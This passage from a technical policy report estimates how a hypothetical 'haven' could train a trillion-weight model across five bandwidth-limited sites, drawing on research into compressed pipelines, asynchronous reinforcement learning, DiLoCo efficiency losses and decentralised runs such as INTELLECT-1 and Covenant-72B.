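A pipeline can also run between sites, with a few layers at each. For every token, a site sends the next site as many values as pass between layers (the model's width) and gets the same number of error values back. This happens for every portion of every batch, so the link is in almost constant use.

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) argue in *SWARM Parallelism* that such traffic matters less as models get wider. In their simplified example, a stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends on the result. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² values. Doubling n requires eight times the computing but only four times the traffic, so the chips work twice as long for each value they send. They call this the square-cube law.

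They tested it with 12 layers on 12 servers, one V100 chip per server, over links of 500 megabits a second. The table gives the share of time the chips spent working.

| Round-trip delay | Layers as wide as BERT's (a small 2018 model) | Layers as wide as GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 82% |
| 10 milliseconds | 12% | 79% |
| 50 milliseconds | 5% | 70% |
| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 60% |

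A delay of 100 milliseconds is typical between continents, so wide layers tolerate distance fairly well. But an H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100, so keeping H100s as busy as the V100s would require links about eight times faster, or 4 gigabits a second for each chip.

An ordinary pipeline also stops if any stage fails. SWARM assigns several machines to each stage, and each machine sends its results to any available machine in the next stage. If a stage loses too many machines, machines from other stages switch to it. In the largest test, a language model was trained for about four weeks on 400 cheap T4 chips that the cloud provider could reclaim at any time. Its learning curve was similar to that of an ordinary run on 128 A100s.

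That model had only a billion weights, but it reused them across many layers, so it took as much computing as a model with 13 billion. Reusing weights also reduced the load on the network. The T4s ran at 92% of the speed they would have reached with a perfect network, but with a standard model this dropped to 46%, and with faster A100 chips to 32%.

A pipeline wouldn't reduce the haven's traffic. Suppose its dense trillion-weight model is 25,600 values wide. The haven's chips process 6.7 million tokens a second, so at 16 bits a value, 2.7 terabits a second would cross each boundary between sites in each direction. That is about as much as ordinary data parallelism needs. The square-cube law reduces traffic per unit of computing, but the haven's sites do so much computing that the total is still large.

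### Compressing what the layers send

Compressing these values by rounding them or dropping the small ones, as the methods for merging copies do, works badly here because each layer builds on the output of the one before. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the paper's experiments, training failed to converge when the values were compressed 100-fold by the usual methods.

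Their own method, which their company Pluralis Research calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that there is less to send. Each layer of a language model adds something to a running list of values, 4,096 long in their main tests. They restrict the weights so that everything the layers add is a combination of the same 40 directions. A site can then send 40 coordinates, and the next site can rebuild all 4,096 values exactly. The starting values for each token don't fit into 40 directions, so every site keeps a fixed table of them and adds the right entry back. Sites send error values back in the same compressed form. About every 500 steps, the method adjusts the directions slightly and sends the new ones to all sites.

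The compression raised the speed of a 2-billion-weight model on 80-megabit-a-second links from 36 tokens a second to 592, compared with 603 on data-centre links. The largest test used a model with 8 billion weights on 64 L4 chips in four cloud regions on three continents. No two consecutive stages were in the same region, and the links ran at 60 to 350 megabits a second. Training was as fast as in a single region, and 13 times faster than without compression.

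The speed results are convincing, but there is less evidence on quality. The compression loses nothing, but a model whose layers can use only 1% of the directions may learn less. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained only one model on the full amount of text suited to its size. That model had 640 million weights, was trained on 12 billion tokens, and did slightly better than the uncompressed version (perplexity 12.53 against 12.61). The haven's model is 1,500 times larger and would see nearly 5,000 times as much text. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralised pipeline training "now well established", which is fair for models of a few billion weights.

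For the haven's five large sites, 100-fold compression would cut a pipeline's traffic to 27 gigabits a second in each direction. Merging copies of the model needs only 7 gigabits a second, so the sites would have no reason to use a pipeline. Compressed pipelines could matter more if the haven's chips were in groups of 16. Twelve such groups could hold the trillion-weight model and process about 13,000 tokens a second, with about 50 megabits a second of compressed traffic between neighbours. But 100,000 chips would make about 520 of these pipelines, which would still have to merge their copies of the model. Merging every 100 steps at 4 bits a value would add 740 megabits a second to each group's traffic. Merging hundreds of copies also wastes more computing than merging five.

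### Experts at different sites

A mixture-of-experts model may need frequent communication between sites, although it seems easier to divide because each token uses only a few of the experts. If an operator puts different experts at different sites, a token's values may have to travel to another site and back dozens of times in the forward pass, and again in the backward pass, because the model selects new experts in every layer.

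DeepSeek v3 has 58 layers with experts and represents each token with 7,168 values. If each token went to just one other site per layer, the token would generate about 27 megabits of traffic at 16 bits a value. The haven's chips could process 180 million tokens a second with such a model, so each of the five sites would have to send nearly a petabit a second. Ordinary data parallelism for the same model needs about a twentieth of that. With sites 300 kilometres apart, the 58 round trips would also add 0.17 seconds of delay to each pass, and the chips would need plenty of other tokens to work on in the meantime.

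Epoch AI names two projects that have split experts between machines, learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025), but none of the largest decentralised runs on its list did this. Ryabinin, who helped develop the 2020 method, and his SWARM colleagues noted that it needs at least 1 gigabit a second of bandwidth and suits only certain model designs. For now, splitting experts between machines adds little to what a haven could do.

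### Reinforcement learning without waiting

All the methods described so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to questions, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

Generating answers is much easier to spread out than pretraining. The chips that generate them don't calculate gradients, so they need to store only the weights, which takes 2 bytes per weight instead of the 14 to 16 needed for training. Sixteen H100s could hold 640 billion weights at that size, or a trillion at 8 bits. Different groups of chips also don't need to communicate with each other while generating answers.

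They do need fairly recent weights. In the synchronous form of reinforcement learning, they stop after each batch of answers and wait for the next version. The asynchronous form removes the wait:

1. The training site finishes version 10 of the weights and starts sending it out.
2. Meanwhile, the generating sites keep writing answers with version 9, several to each question.
3. A program scores the answers, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests.
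4. The generating sites send the answers and scores back to the training site.
5. The training site compares each answer with the average for its question. If one answer in four is right, the average score is 0.25, so the right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Training on these differences produces version 11.
6. The generating sites switch to version 10 when it arrives.

The training site always learns from answers that a slightly older version of the model wrote. Stale answers do less harm than stale gradients, because a correct answer is still correct and worth learning from after the model changes.

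In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a 32-billion-weight model with volunteers' chips around the world. The volunteers' chips generated the answers, and the researchers' company, Prime Intellect, ran the central training cluster. In preliminary tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, answers up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones. The main run used a delay of two steps.

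For each round, the volunteers' computers generated 16 answers to each of 256 questions. Relay servers sent them the 62 gigabytes of new weights in an average of 14 minutes, or about 590 megabits a second. In a run with shorter answers, the first answers arrived 10 minutes after the broadcast, and the training cluster had a full batch after 22 minutes. Training on a batch also took about 22 minutes, so the cluster was rarely idle. The volunteers' computers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, partly because the system discarded questions on which every answer got the same score.

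The model improved only a little. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on coding problems, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the base model, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than its base model, though they say the cause may not be the decentralised training. So INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that reinforcement learning can be decentralised than that doing so produces strong models.

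### Sending only the weights that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent out its full weights with every update. For the haven's model, that would mean sending 2 terabytes to each generating site, which would take 27 minutes per site on a 10 Gbit/s line. Several groups showed in 2026 that almost none of this data needs to be sent.

The reason is rounding. In the usual 16-bit format, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value disappears. Reinforcement learning steps are typically around 3 millionths. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 80 millionths before its 16-bit version changes, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Until then, the 32-bit master copy at the training site stores the small changes. The generating sites use only the 16-bit version, so the training site can send just the values that differ from last time, with exactly the same result as sending them all.

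Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same at each step in models of up to 7 billion weights. For the largest model, an update shrank from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. The system needed about 0.2 gigabits a second, instead of 20, to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in models from 8 billion to 671 billion weights, with updates 60 to 101 times smaller. The biggest model had the smallest share of changed weights, below 0.5% after the first few steps.

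This saving is specific to reinforcement learning. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuroraRL* that pretraining takes steps about a hundred times larger, which changes far more of the weights each time.

Ruan and colleagues also tested a complete system, with models of 4 to 14 billion weights in up to four regions on three continents, connected by links of 1 to 10 gigabits a second. Throughput was within 9% of what they got in a single data centre with fast links. *TensorHub* (2026) used a second data centre to generate the answers. Only the first copy of the model there waited 2.5 seconds for new weights to arrive over the long-distance link, and the others fetched them locally.

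The largest example is Composer 2, a commercial model from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor trained it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model with about a trillion weights. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), clusters in the US and Europe generated the answers. At each step, the training cluster uploaded the changes to the model's weights, "a handful of gigabytes", to ordinary cloud storage. The other clusters, which had no direct connection to the training cluster, then downloaded them.

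The haven could do the same, with one site training and the other four generating answers. At a hundredth of the full size, each update would be 20 gigabytes. A single 10 Gbit/s line could send it to one site in 16 seconds, or to all four in about a minute. The answers are text, so even 80,000 chips would produce no more than a few hundred megabits a second. A mixture-of-experts model may need more bandwidth. Cursor's generating clusters also returned a record of which experts had handled each token in every layer, which can be far larger than the text.

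Even the training part may not have to stay at one site. Miahi and Belilovsky merged separately trained copies of a model during reinforcement learning, sending only changes big enough to alter the 16-bit weights. Their method matched DiLoCo's results with less than a seventeenth of its traffic, though again on models of at most 7 billion weights.

### How much of the computing has moved

A restriction that blocks pretraining across sites would do little to stop this kind of reinforcement learning. How much that matters depends partly on how developers divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and few of them publish figures.

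Reinforcement learning has grown. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other further training. The most specific figure comes from Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), which reports that about 85% of the total computing for Cursor's Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training on top of Kimi K2.5. That share isn't all reinforcement learning, since Cursor's recipe for Composer 2 also included more pretraining. A company that starts from another company's model will also do less pretraining than one that starts from scratch.

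Pretraining also continues. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed the problems that held its pretraining back. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing. Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin.

Shares of computing also understate how long reinforcement learning occupies the chips, because writing answers uses them inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. If a haven divided its FLOP equally between the two and its chips ran at the middle of each range, reinforcement learning would occupy them for two-thirds of the time. If writing answers took four-fifths of that time, roughly in line with INTELLECT-2, more than half of all chip time would need no fast links between sites.

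The restriction wouldn't necessarily be only half as effective, because reinforcement learning needs a capable base model to start from. A haven that can't pretrain one can still download a published model, such as Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used. The shift to reinforcement learning therefore weakens a network restriction most when a haven is willing to build on published models, but the restriction keeps most of its effect on a haven that wants a better base model than anyone has published.

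The level of the bandwidth limit also matters. In Scher and Thiergart's example, groups of 128 chips have an outside connection that can carry the text a finished model writes but not gradients. A group of 128 H100s can hold the haven's model for writing answers, though not for training. If the connection carried 1 gigabit a second, a full gradient would take more than four hours to send, but a 20-gigabyte weight update would arrive in under three minutes, so the group could write answers for a training site elsewhere. A cap of 1 megabit a second would still leave room for the text, which needs only about 0.2 megabits a second, but the same update would take almost two days. That is much too long, because researchers have tested delays of only a handful of steps.

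## Estimating how much computing a split run wastes

The methods that cut the haven's traffic 400-fold also make its training less efficient. Copies that merge only every 15 minutes usually learn a little less from the same text than a single model. The efficiency loss is the computing a split run needs to reach a given quality, divided by the computing a single-site run needs to reach it. If the loss is a factor of 2, the haven would need twice as many chips, or twice as many days, to get the model it could have trained on one campus.

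Researchers rarely measure the wasted computing directly. They usually give a split run and an ordinary run the same amount of computing and report how much higher the split run's loss is. Converting that gap into computing requires a scaling law, which is a formula, fitted to many runs, that predicts loss from model size.

### What a gap in loss costs

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, use the common rule of 20 tokens per weight. At six operations per weight per token, a model with N weights needs

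6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP

and doubling the model takes four times the computing. For ordinary training, they fitted the law

loss ≈ 18.1 × N^−0.0953

Computing grows with the square of N, so the loss falls only with computing to the power of 0.048. Lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes 1.01^(1/0.048), or about 1.23, times the computing, so even a gap that looks tiny in a table of results can take a lot of computing to close.

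Developers often overtrain models, meaning they train them on more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The compute-optimal choice for the haven's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would be 1.7 trillion weights and 34 trillion tokens, but the haven also overtrains, using one trillion weights and 58 trillion tokens. That is 58 tokens per weight, about three times the rule's 20.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

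Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. They trained each size in the ordinary way and with one, two, four and eight copies that merged every 30 steps. They tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination, then used the fitted laws to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights. The table gives the split runs' loss relative to ordinary training on the same amount of text.

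| Weights | Ordinary loss | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

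Using more copies made the result worse at nearly every model size, but the penalty shrank as models grew. With eight copies, the penalty was equivalent to needing 2.2 times the computing for a model with 35 million weights and 1.25 times for one with 2.4 billion.

The single-copy column differs from ordinary training, even though one copy has nothing to merge with, because the outer optimiser still applies momentum. That momentum alone was enough to beat ordinary training at every size. It also meant that doubling or quadrupling the batch size hardly affected the single copy, while the same change made ordinary training much worse. A developer with one big campus can use an outer optimiser too, so comparing a split run with ordinary training slightly understates the waste. Against a single copy with an outer optimiser, the compute multiplier for eight copies at 2.4 billion weights rises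 from 1.25 to about 1.35.

The haven's model is 100 times bigger than the largest in the table, so the main question is whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate law for each number of copies and found that loss fell faster with model size when there were more copies (an exponent of 0.0992 for four copies and 0.1018 for eight, against 0.0953 for ordinary training). Taken literally, these laws predict that four copies will overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion weights and eight copies at about 10 billion. Two copies did overtake ordinary training as predicted, but four copies were still 0.3% behind at 10 billion weights, when they should have been about 0.35% ahead. They were no closer than at 2.4 billion. The settings for the two largest models were predicted rather than tuned, so they may have been slightly off.

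They also fitted one law for all numbers of copies, M:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

In this formula, the penalty for extra copies is the same at every model size. Cancelling it takes M^0.236 times as much computing, where M is the number of copies, or 1.63 times as much for eight copies. The formula can't capture how the gap shrinks as models grow, and it was the worst of four at predicting the results for models with 2.4 billion weights when those results were left out of the fit. The best of the four let the benefit of size depend on the number of copies. So the same experiments can support a penalty that disappears in large models or one that never shrinks, depending on the formula.

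### Larger tests

*MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 15 billion weights and up to 16 copies. It replaced AdamW at each site with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the copies' changes agree better. Sixteen copies nearly matched a single copy using Muon, and equalled ordinary AdamW training on benchmarks. The comparison with Muon is more informative, because a single site could also use it.

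In Google's comparisons at up to 9 billion weights, models trained with eight copies scored about the same on text as models trained the ordinary way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also describes a 2-billion-weight model that trained with four copies for half of its computing and 16 for the other half, and scored almost the same as with four throughout. But benchmarks can easily miss a small efficiency loss. In Google's ordinary runs, going from 5 to 9 billion weights took 3.5 times the computing and raised the text score by 5.3 points. At that rate, if a split run needed 1.25 times the computing to match an ordinary one, its score at equal computing would be about one point lower, which is hard to tell from noise.

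Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a much less favourable result in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* They trained a 550-million-weight chatbot with eight copies, merging every 100 steps in pretraining. After fine-tuning, it scored 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing, while the ordinary version scored 33%. Switching to ordinary training after pretraining didn't help. They concluded that DiLoCo had damaged the model in ways the pretraining loss doesn't show. However, their pretraining loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher than in the ordinary run, about four times the gap that Charles and colleagues found for the same model size and number of copies. Poor settings could explain much of that gap. Google's team also reports that its method didn't harm later training stages. The result is still a reason to check a split model after fine-tuning rather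 than rely on its loss alone.

### Where the waste comes from

When a run is split across many copies of a model, most of the increase in loss can occur even if the copies have no time to drift apart between merges. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained 64 copies of a 178-million-weight model and averaged them after every step. The loss was 9.6% higher than in ordinary training, compared with 11.4% higher when the copies merged every 30 steps.

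They trace this to AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its usual size. In ordinary training, the sites first average their gradients, which cancels much of the noise, and then divide. In DiLoCo, each copy divides its own gradient, which is noisier because it comes from a small share of the batch, and averaging afterwards doesn't give the same result. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds a related effect even in plain gradient descent, where splitting the same total batch among more copies adds noise.

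Other optimisers work much better than AdamW in split runs. Belilovsky and colleagues found that, with 96 copies of a 512-million-weight model, the loss was 12% higher than in ordinary training when both used AdamW, but only 2.1% higher when both used an optimiser called SPlus. The split run therefore used roughly 16 times as much computing as an ordinary run would need to reach the same loss with AdamW, and 1.6 times as much with SPlus. Compared with the best ordinary run, which used a different optimiser, the factor for SPlus was about 2.4.

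**Long gaps between merges.** Charles and colleagues also tried merging every 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. Merging at every step gave the worst loss. Among the longer gaps, loss rose with the gap, though less so in larger models. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, measured this for eight copies of a 178-million-weight model. Going from 30 steps to 120 raised the loss by 0.9%, equivalent to about 1.2 times the computing, and going from 30 to 240 raised it by 2%, equivalent to about 1.6 times. Some variants are more sensitive to the gap. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the perplexity of a variant that keeps training while it merges rose from 19.4 to 23.2 when the gap grew from 100 steps to 500. The haven's dense model merges every 100 steps, which is within the tested range, but a mixture-of-experts model on 10 Gbit/s lines would need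 a gap of 1,300 steps, which is well outside it.

Compressing updates to 4-bit values (a 0.09% penalty) and merging them late (a penalty under 0.2%) together add at most about 6% to the computing a run needs, as long as the operator stays within the settings that worked.

Chips use no FLOP while they wait for data, but the waiting makes the run longer. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion weights, merging every 100 steps, and found that it needed a bandwidth of 2 gigabits a second to keep the chips working half the time and 34 gigabits a second to keep them working 95% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of this waiting.

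Splitting can also save time, because a broken chip stops only one copy. In Google's failure simulation, a system of 150,000 chips spent 88% of its time on useful work with ordinary training and 96% with four copies. A haven with equally unreliable hardware would get about 9% more useful work from its chips.

An operator whose sites can't hold a compute-optimal model has to overtrain a smaller one, and each additional token improves it less. Spending the haven's whole compute budget on a model of 90 billion weights, about the most that sixteen H100s can hold, would take 640 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the 300 trillion that Thérien and colleagues cite as an estimate of all available text. The haven's large sites don't have this problem, and its threefold overtraining shouldn't make the split waste more compute. When Charles and colleagues overtrained models by factors of 4 and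 16 with up to four copies, the differences between methods stayed about the same.

### Epoch AI's rule of thumb

Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as meaning that going from one copy to eight costs about 1.5 times the computing. The figure is Epoch AI's inference, but it falls between the 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion weights and the 1.63 from the joint law. Epoch AI then extends it "naively" to 10,000 copies. If every eightfold increase multiplies the cost by 1.5, the cost for M copies is

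efficiency loss = 1.5^(log₈ M) ≈ M^0.195

which gives 6 for 10,000 copies.

Horoi and colleagues trained a 512-million-weight model with up to 64 copies, which allows a partial check. The table shows their losses converted to computing, using the difference between their ordinary runs at two sizes. The last column is for IsoLoCo, their improved merging method, which evens out the averaged change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it.

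| Copies | Rule of thumb | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

The rule fits standard DiLoCo well at eight copies but greatly underestimates the computing needed at higher counts. Going from 32 copies to 64 more than doubled the computing needed, so under these conditions the second 32 copies would have added nothing useful. IsoLoCo needed less computing than the rule predicts at every count. A value below 1 means it needed less than ordinary training, but a single site could again get part of that advantage. Compared with a single copy that also used IsoLoCo, eight copies needed about 1.2 times as much computing and 64 needed about 3.1 times as much.

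With very many copies, a split run could waste less compute than the rule suggests, because splitting has so far hurt larger models less, and better optimisers and merging methods help most when there are many copies. Batch size also matters. In the Horoi experiments with 64 copies, each copy got only about 32,000 tokens per step. A frontier run has much bigger batches to divide among its copies, but it also benefits from bigger batches, so the comparison isn't exact.

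There are also reasons to expect more waste. These experiments used at most 128 copies, on a model with 178 million weights, where standard DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than ordinary training's and IsoLoCo's was 9.7% higher. Nobody has tested anything near 10,000 copies. Even a batch of 60 million tokens would leave each of 10,000 copies with 6,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. The rule also comes from runs that merged every 30 steps, so it leaves out the extra waste from merging less often. A given percentage gap in loss probably also means more wasted computing at the frontier, because loss falls more slowly as models grow. Between 4 and 10 billion weights, Charles and colleagues' ordinary runs improved slowly enough that closing a 1% gap would take about 34% more computing instead of 23%.

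The estimate of 6 for 10,000 copies is therefore little more than a guess. Five copies is within the range that researchers have tested, so the remaining uncertainty there is mostly about the size of the model.

### The haven's loss

With five sites, the rule gives 5^0.195, or about 1.37. The haven's run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a single-site run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

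A more favourable estimate of 1.1 for five copies is reasonable if the penalty in a trillion-weight model stays about as small as in the largest four-copy test, where the gap of 0.3% at 10 billion weights was equivalent to 6% to 9% more computing. A pessimistic estimate is about 1.9. This multiplies the joint law's figure of 1.46 for five copies at any size by 1.2 for merging every 100 steps instead of 30, and by 1.06 for compressed and late updates. It is probably too high, because the factor of 1.2 comes from a very small model.

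| Assumption | Efficiency loss | Equivalent single-site run | Days to make up the loss | Or chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1.1 | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 110 | 110,000 |
| Rule of thumb | 1.37 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 137 | 137,000 |
| Pessimistic | 1.9 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 190 | 190,000 |

The last two columns follow the scaling laws in assuming that the haven spends the additional computing on both a larger model and more text. Under the rule of thumb, the model and the text would each grow by about 17%. If the haven kept the model the same size and only added text, it would need somewhat more computing.

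These estimates also assume that the additional chips go to the existing five sites. If the haven had to build new sites of 20,000 chips, each would add another copy and raise the efficiency loss. Under the rule of thumb, seven sites would fall just short of a single campus with 100,000 chips, so the haven would need eight, or 160,000 chips in all. With a limit on the size of each site, the haven would therefore need more additional chips than the loss for five sites suggests. But if it kept its five sites, it could make up the loss by training for three more months, even on the pessimistic estimate.

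## What has been trained across separate sites so far

The estimates of efficiency loss come from experiments on models with at most 15 billion weights, which researchers trained mainly to compare methods. A few groups have trained larger models over real or simulated slow links. All of these runs were far smaller than the haven's, but they show which problems appear outside a controlled test.

The percentages in the table are average scores on seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, calculated from results in *Covenant-72B*, which tested all the models the same way. Meta trained LLaMA-2-7B and the open research project LLM360 trained K2, both in ordinary clusters. The FLOP figures assume six operations per weight per token.

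| Run | Weights | FLOP | Sites | Link | Method | Against single-site training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, over the internet | About 0.3 Gbit/s per site during merges | DiLoCo, 8-bit values | 57.7%; LLaMA-2-7B 61.3% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Several, over the internet | – | DeMo | 49.0%; LLaMA-2-7B 61.3% |
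| DiLoCoX (China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs, 2025) | 107 billion | Probably under 10^22 | 20 machines, distance simulated | 1 Gbit/s, simulated | DiLoCo with a pipeline and compression | Loss 4.20; ordinary training 3.90 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 on average, over the internet | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 up (but see below) | SparseLoCo | 69.6%; K2 69.3% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google DeepMind, 2026) | 12 billion | – | Four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Decoupled DiLoCo | Speed test only |
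| Core Automation (November 2026) | About 32 billion, mixture of experts | – | Two, about 14,500 km apart | 25 Gbit/s | – | – |

### Training over the internet

INTELLECT-1 used nearly plain DiLoCo, and its only further reduction in communication came from sending 8-bit values. Up to 14 contributors each supplied a machine with eight H100s. According to Epoch AI, the machines trained for 38 minutes, or 100 local steps, and then stopped for 7 minutes to merge. The Covenant team cites a slightly longer merge of 8.3 minutes with 14 machines, so the chips were training 82% of the time. Moving the data in 8.3 minutes requires about 300 megabits a second per machine, which a good household fibre line could carry.

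INTELLECT-1 was weak, as are most models trained with so little compute. LLaMA-2-7B used 1.4 times as much and scored 3.6 points higher on average. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a Chinese model from around the same time that used a similar amount. The rule of thumb for efficiency loss predicts a factor of about 1.7 for 14 copies of the model, but neither comparison is precise enough to test that.

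Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests. On the hardest, which has four possible answers per question, it scored 24%, no better than guessing. Its method, DeMo, may be partly responsible, but the tests are in English, and its training text also included computer code and other languages. The version the Covenant team tested also came from a project that was still under way. Without an ordinary run on the same text for comparison, the result is weak evidence about the effect of splitting training across sites.

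Covenant-72B is the most useful of the internet runs. The model is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, and in March 2026 its team called the run the largest to date. Each contributor brought at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and merged with the others every 30 local steps. At a merge, a contributor sent only 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took 14 bits, 2 for the value itself and 12 for its position. This cut a message from 288 gigabytes at full 32-bit precision to about 2 gigabytes. The chips trained for 20 minutes between merges and each merge took 70 seconds, so they were busy 94.5% of the time.

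The Covenant team's 70-second figure is for connections of 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. Those speeds can't be the limit for a whole contributor, because in a full round of 20 contributors, each one downloads 19 messages of 2 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The numbers roughly fit if the limit applied separately to each of a contributor's eight chips, for a total of 4 gigabits a second. An assessor who took the published speed literally would probably assume a much slower line than the run used. But the downloads average only about 240 megabits a second over a whole round, so the slower line might have been enough if the chips had kept training during the transfer.

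Covenant-72B had almost the same average score as K2, which has 65 billion weights and used about 15% more computing. LLaMA-2-70B used 1.8 times as much computing as Covenant-72B and scored 71.3%. That looks like little or no efficiency loss, whereas the rule of thumb predicts a factor of 1.7 for 17 copies. But the three models learned from different text with different recipes, and better text could easily hide a loss of that size. The Covenant team also says the comparison isn't fully controlled.

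The run eases the worry, raised by the nanochat test, about how models from split training perform after fine-tuning. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 67.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 67.9% for K2's. It was much better than K2's at following instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) and much worse at school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%). Differences this large in both directions probably come from the fine-tuning data, and the scores show no sign of general damage from split training.

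The team had to make adjustments during the run. Fewer contributors took part than planned, so the team stretched the schedule for reducing the local step size. Late in training, the loss stopped improving until the team cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65. A haven training for the first time at 700 times this scale should expect similar surprises, and they would cost it more.

Much of Covenant's other engineering would be unnecessary in a haven where the government runs all the machines itself. Anyone could join Covenant without approval, so a program called Gauntlet checked the contributions. It measured how much each one lowered the loss on a small sample of text and chose up to 20 for the merge. It also compared the improvement on the text a contributor was supposed to have used with the improvement on other text. A contributor whose work helped more on the other text had probably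 copied it from someone else, and got a negative score.

### The run with more than 100 billion weights

DiLoCoX has the largest model in the table and by far the least training. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a method for models too big for one machine. A pipeline splits each copy of the model between several machines, the copies merge after about 125 local steps, and training continues during the merge. They used the method on a 107-billion-weight version of the Chinese model Qwen1.5, and report that, over links of 1 gigabit a second, it ran 357 times as fast as ordinary training.

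The team simulated separate sites by using software to slow the links between 20 machines holding 160 A800 chips. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 418* that the team only partially trained its models. Training stopped after 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. If each step used a million tokens, which is a generous guess, the run would have covered 4 billion tokens, or 40 passes through the collection. That would have taken 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about half a percent of Covenant-72B's total. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a model this size needs about 2 trillion tokens.

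DiLoCoX also reduced the model's quality by more than the "negligible" amount Qi and colleagues describe. After 4,000 steps, the loss was 4.20 with DiLoCoX and 3.90 with ordinary training, or a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49. Under the scaling laws, a gap that size in a finished run would correspond to more than a fourfold waste of computing. Those laws don't apply so early in training, and the gap might have closed later, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

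Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, which shows where the gap came from.

| Version | Loss | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.90 | 10 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

Compression tripled the speed and accounted for more than half of the gap. Even the full version processed only 3,728 tokens a second, which means the 160 A800s were performing about 2.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second in total, roughly 5% of what they can do. Most of the 357-fold speed-up reflects how slowly ordinary training runs on such links.

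DiLoCoX shows that the software can handle a 107-billion-weight model on slow links, but not that anyone can train such a model to a useful standard this way. It is therefore a weak precedent for this kind of training, and Covenant-72B is a better one.

### Longer distances

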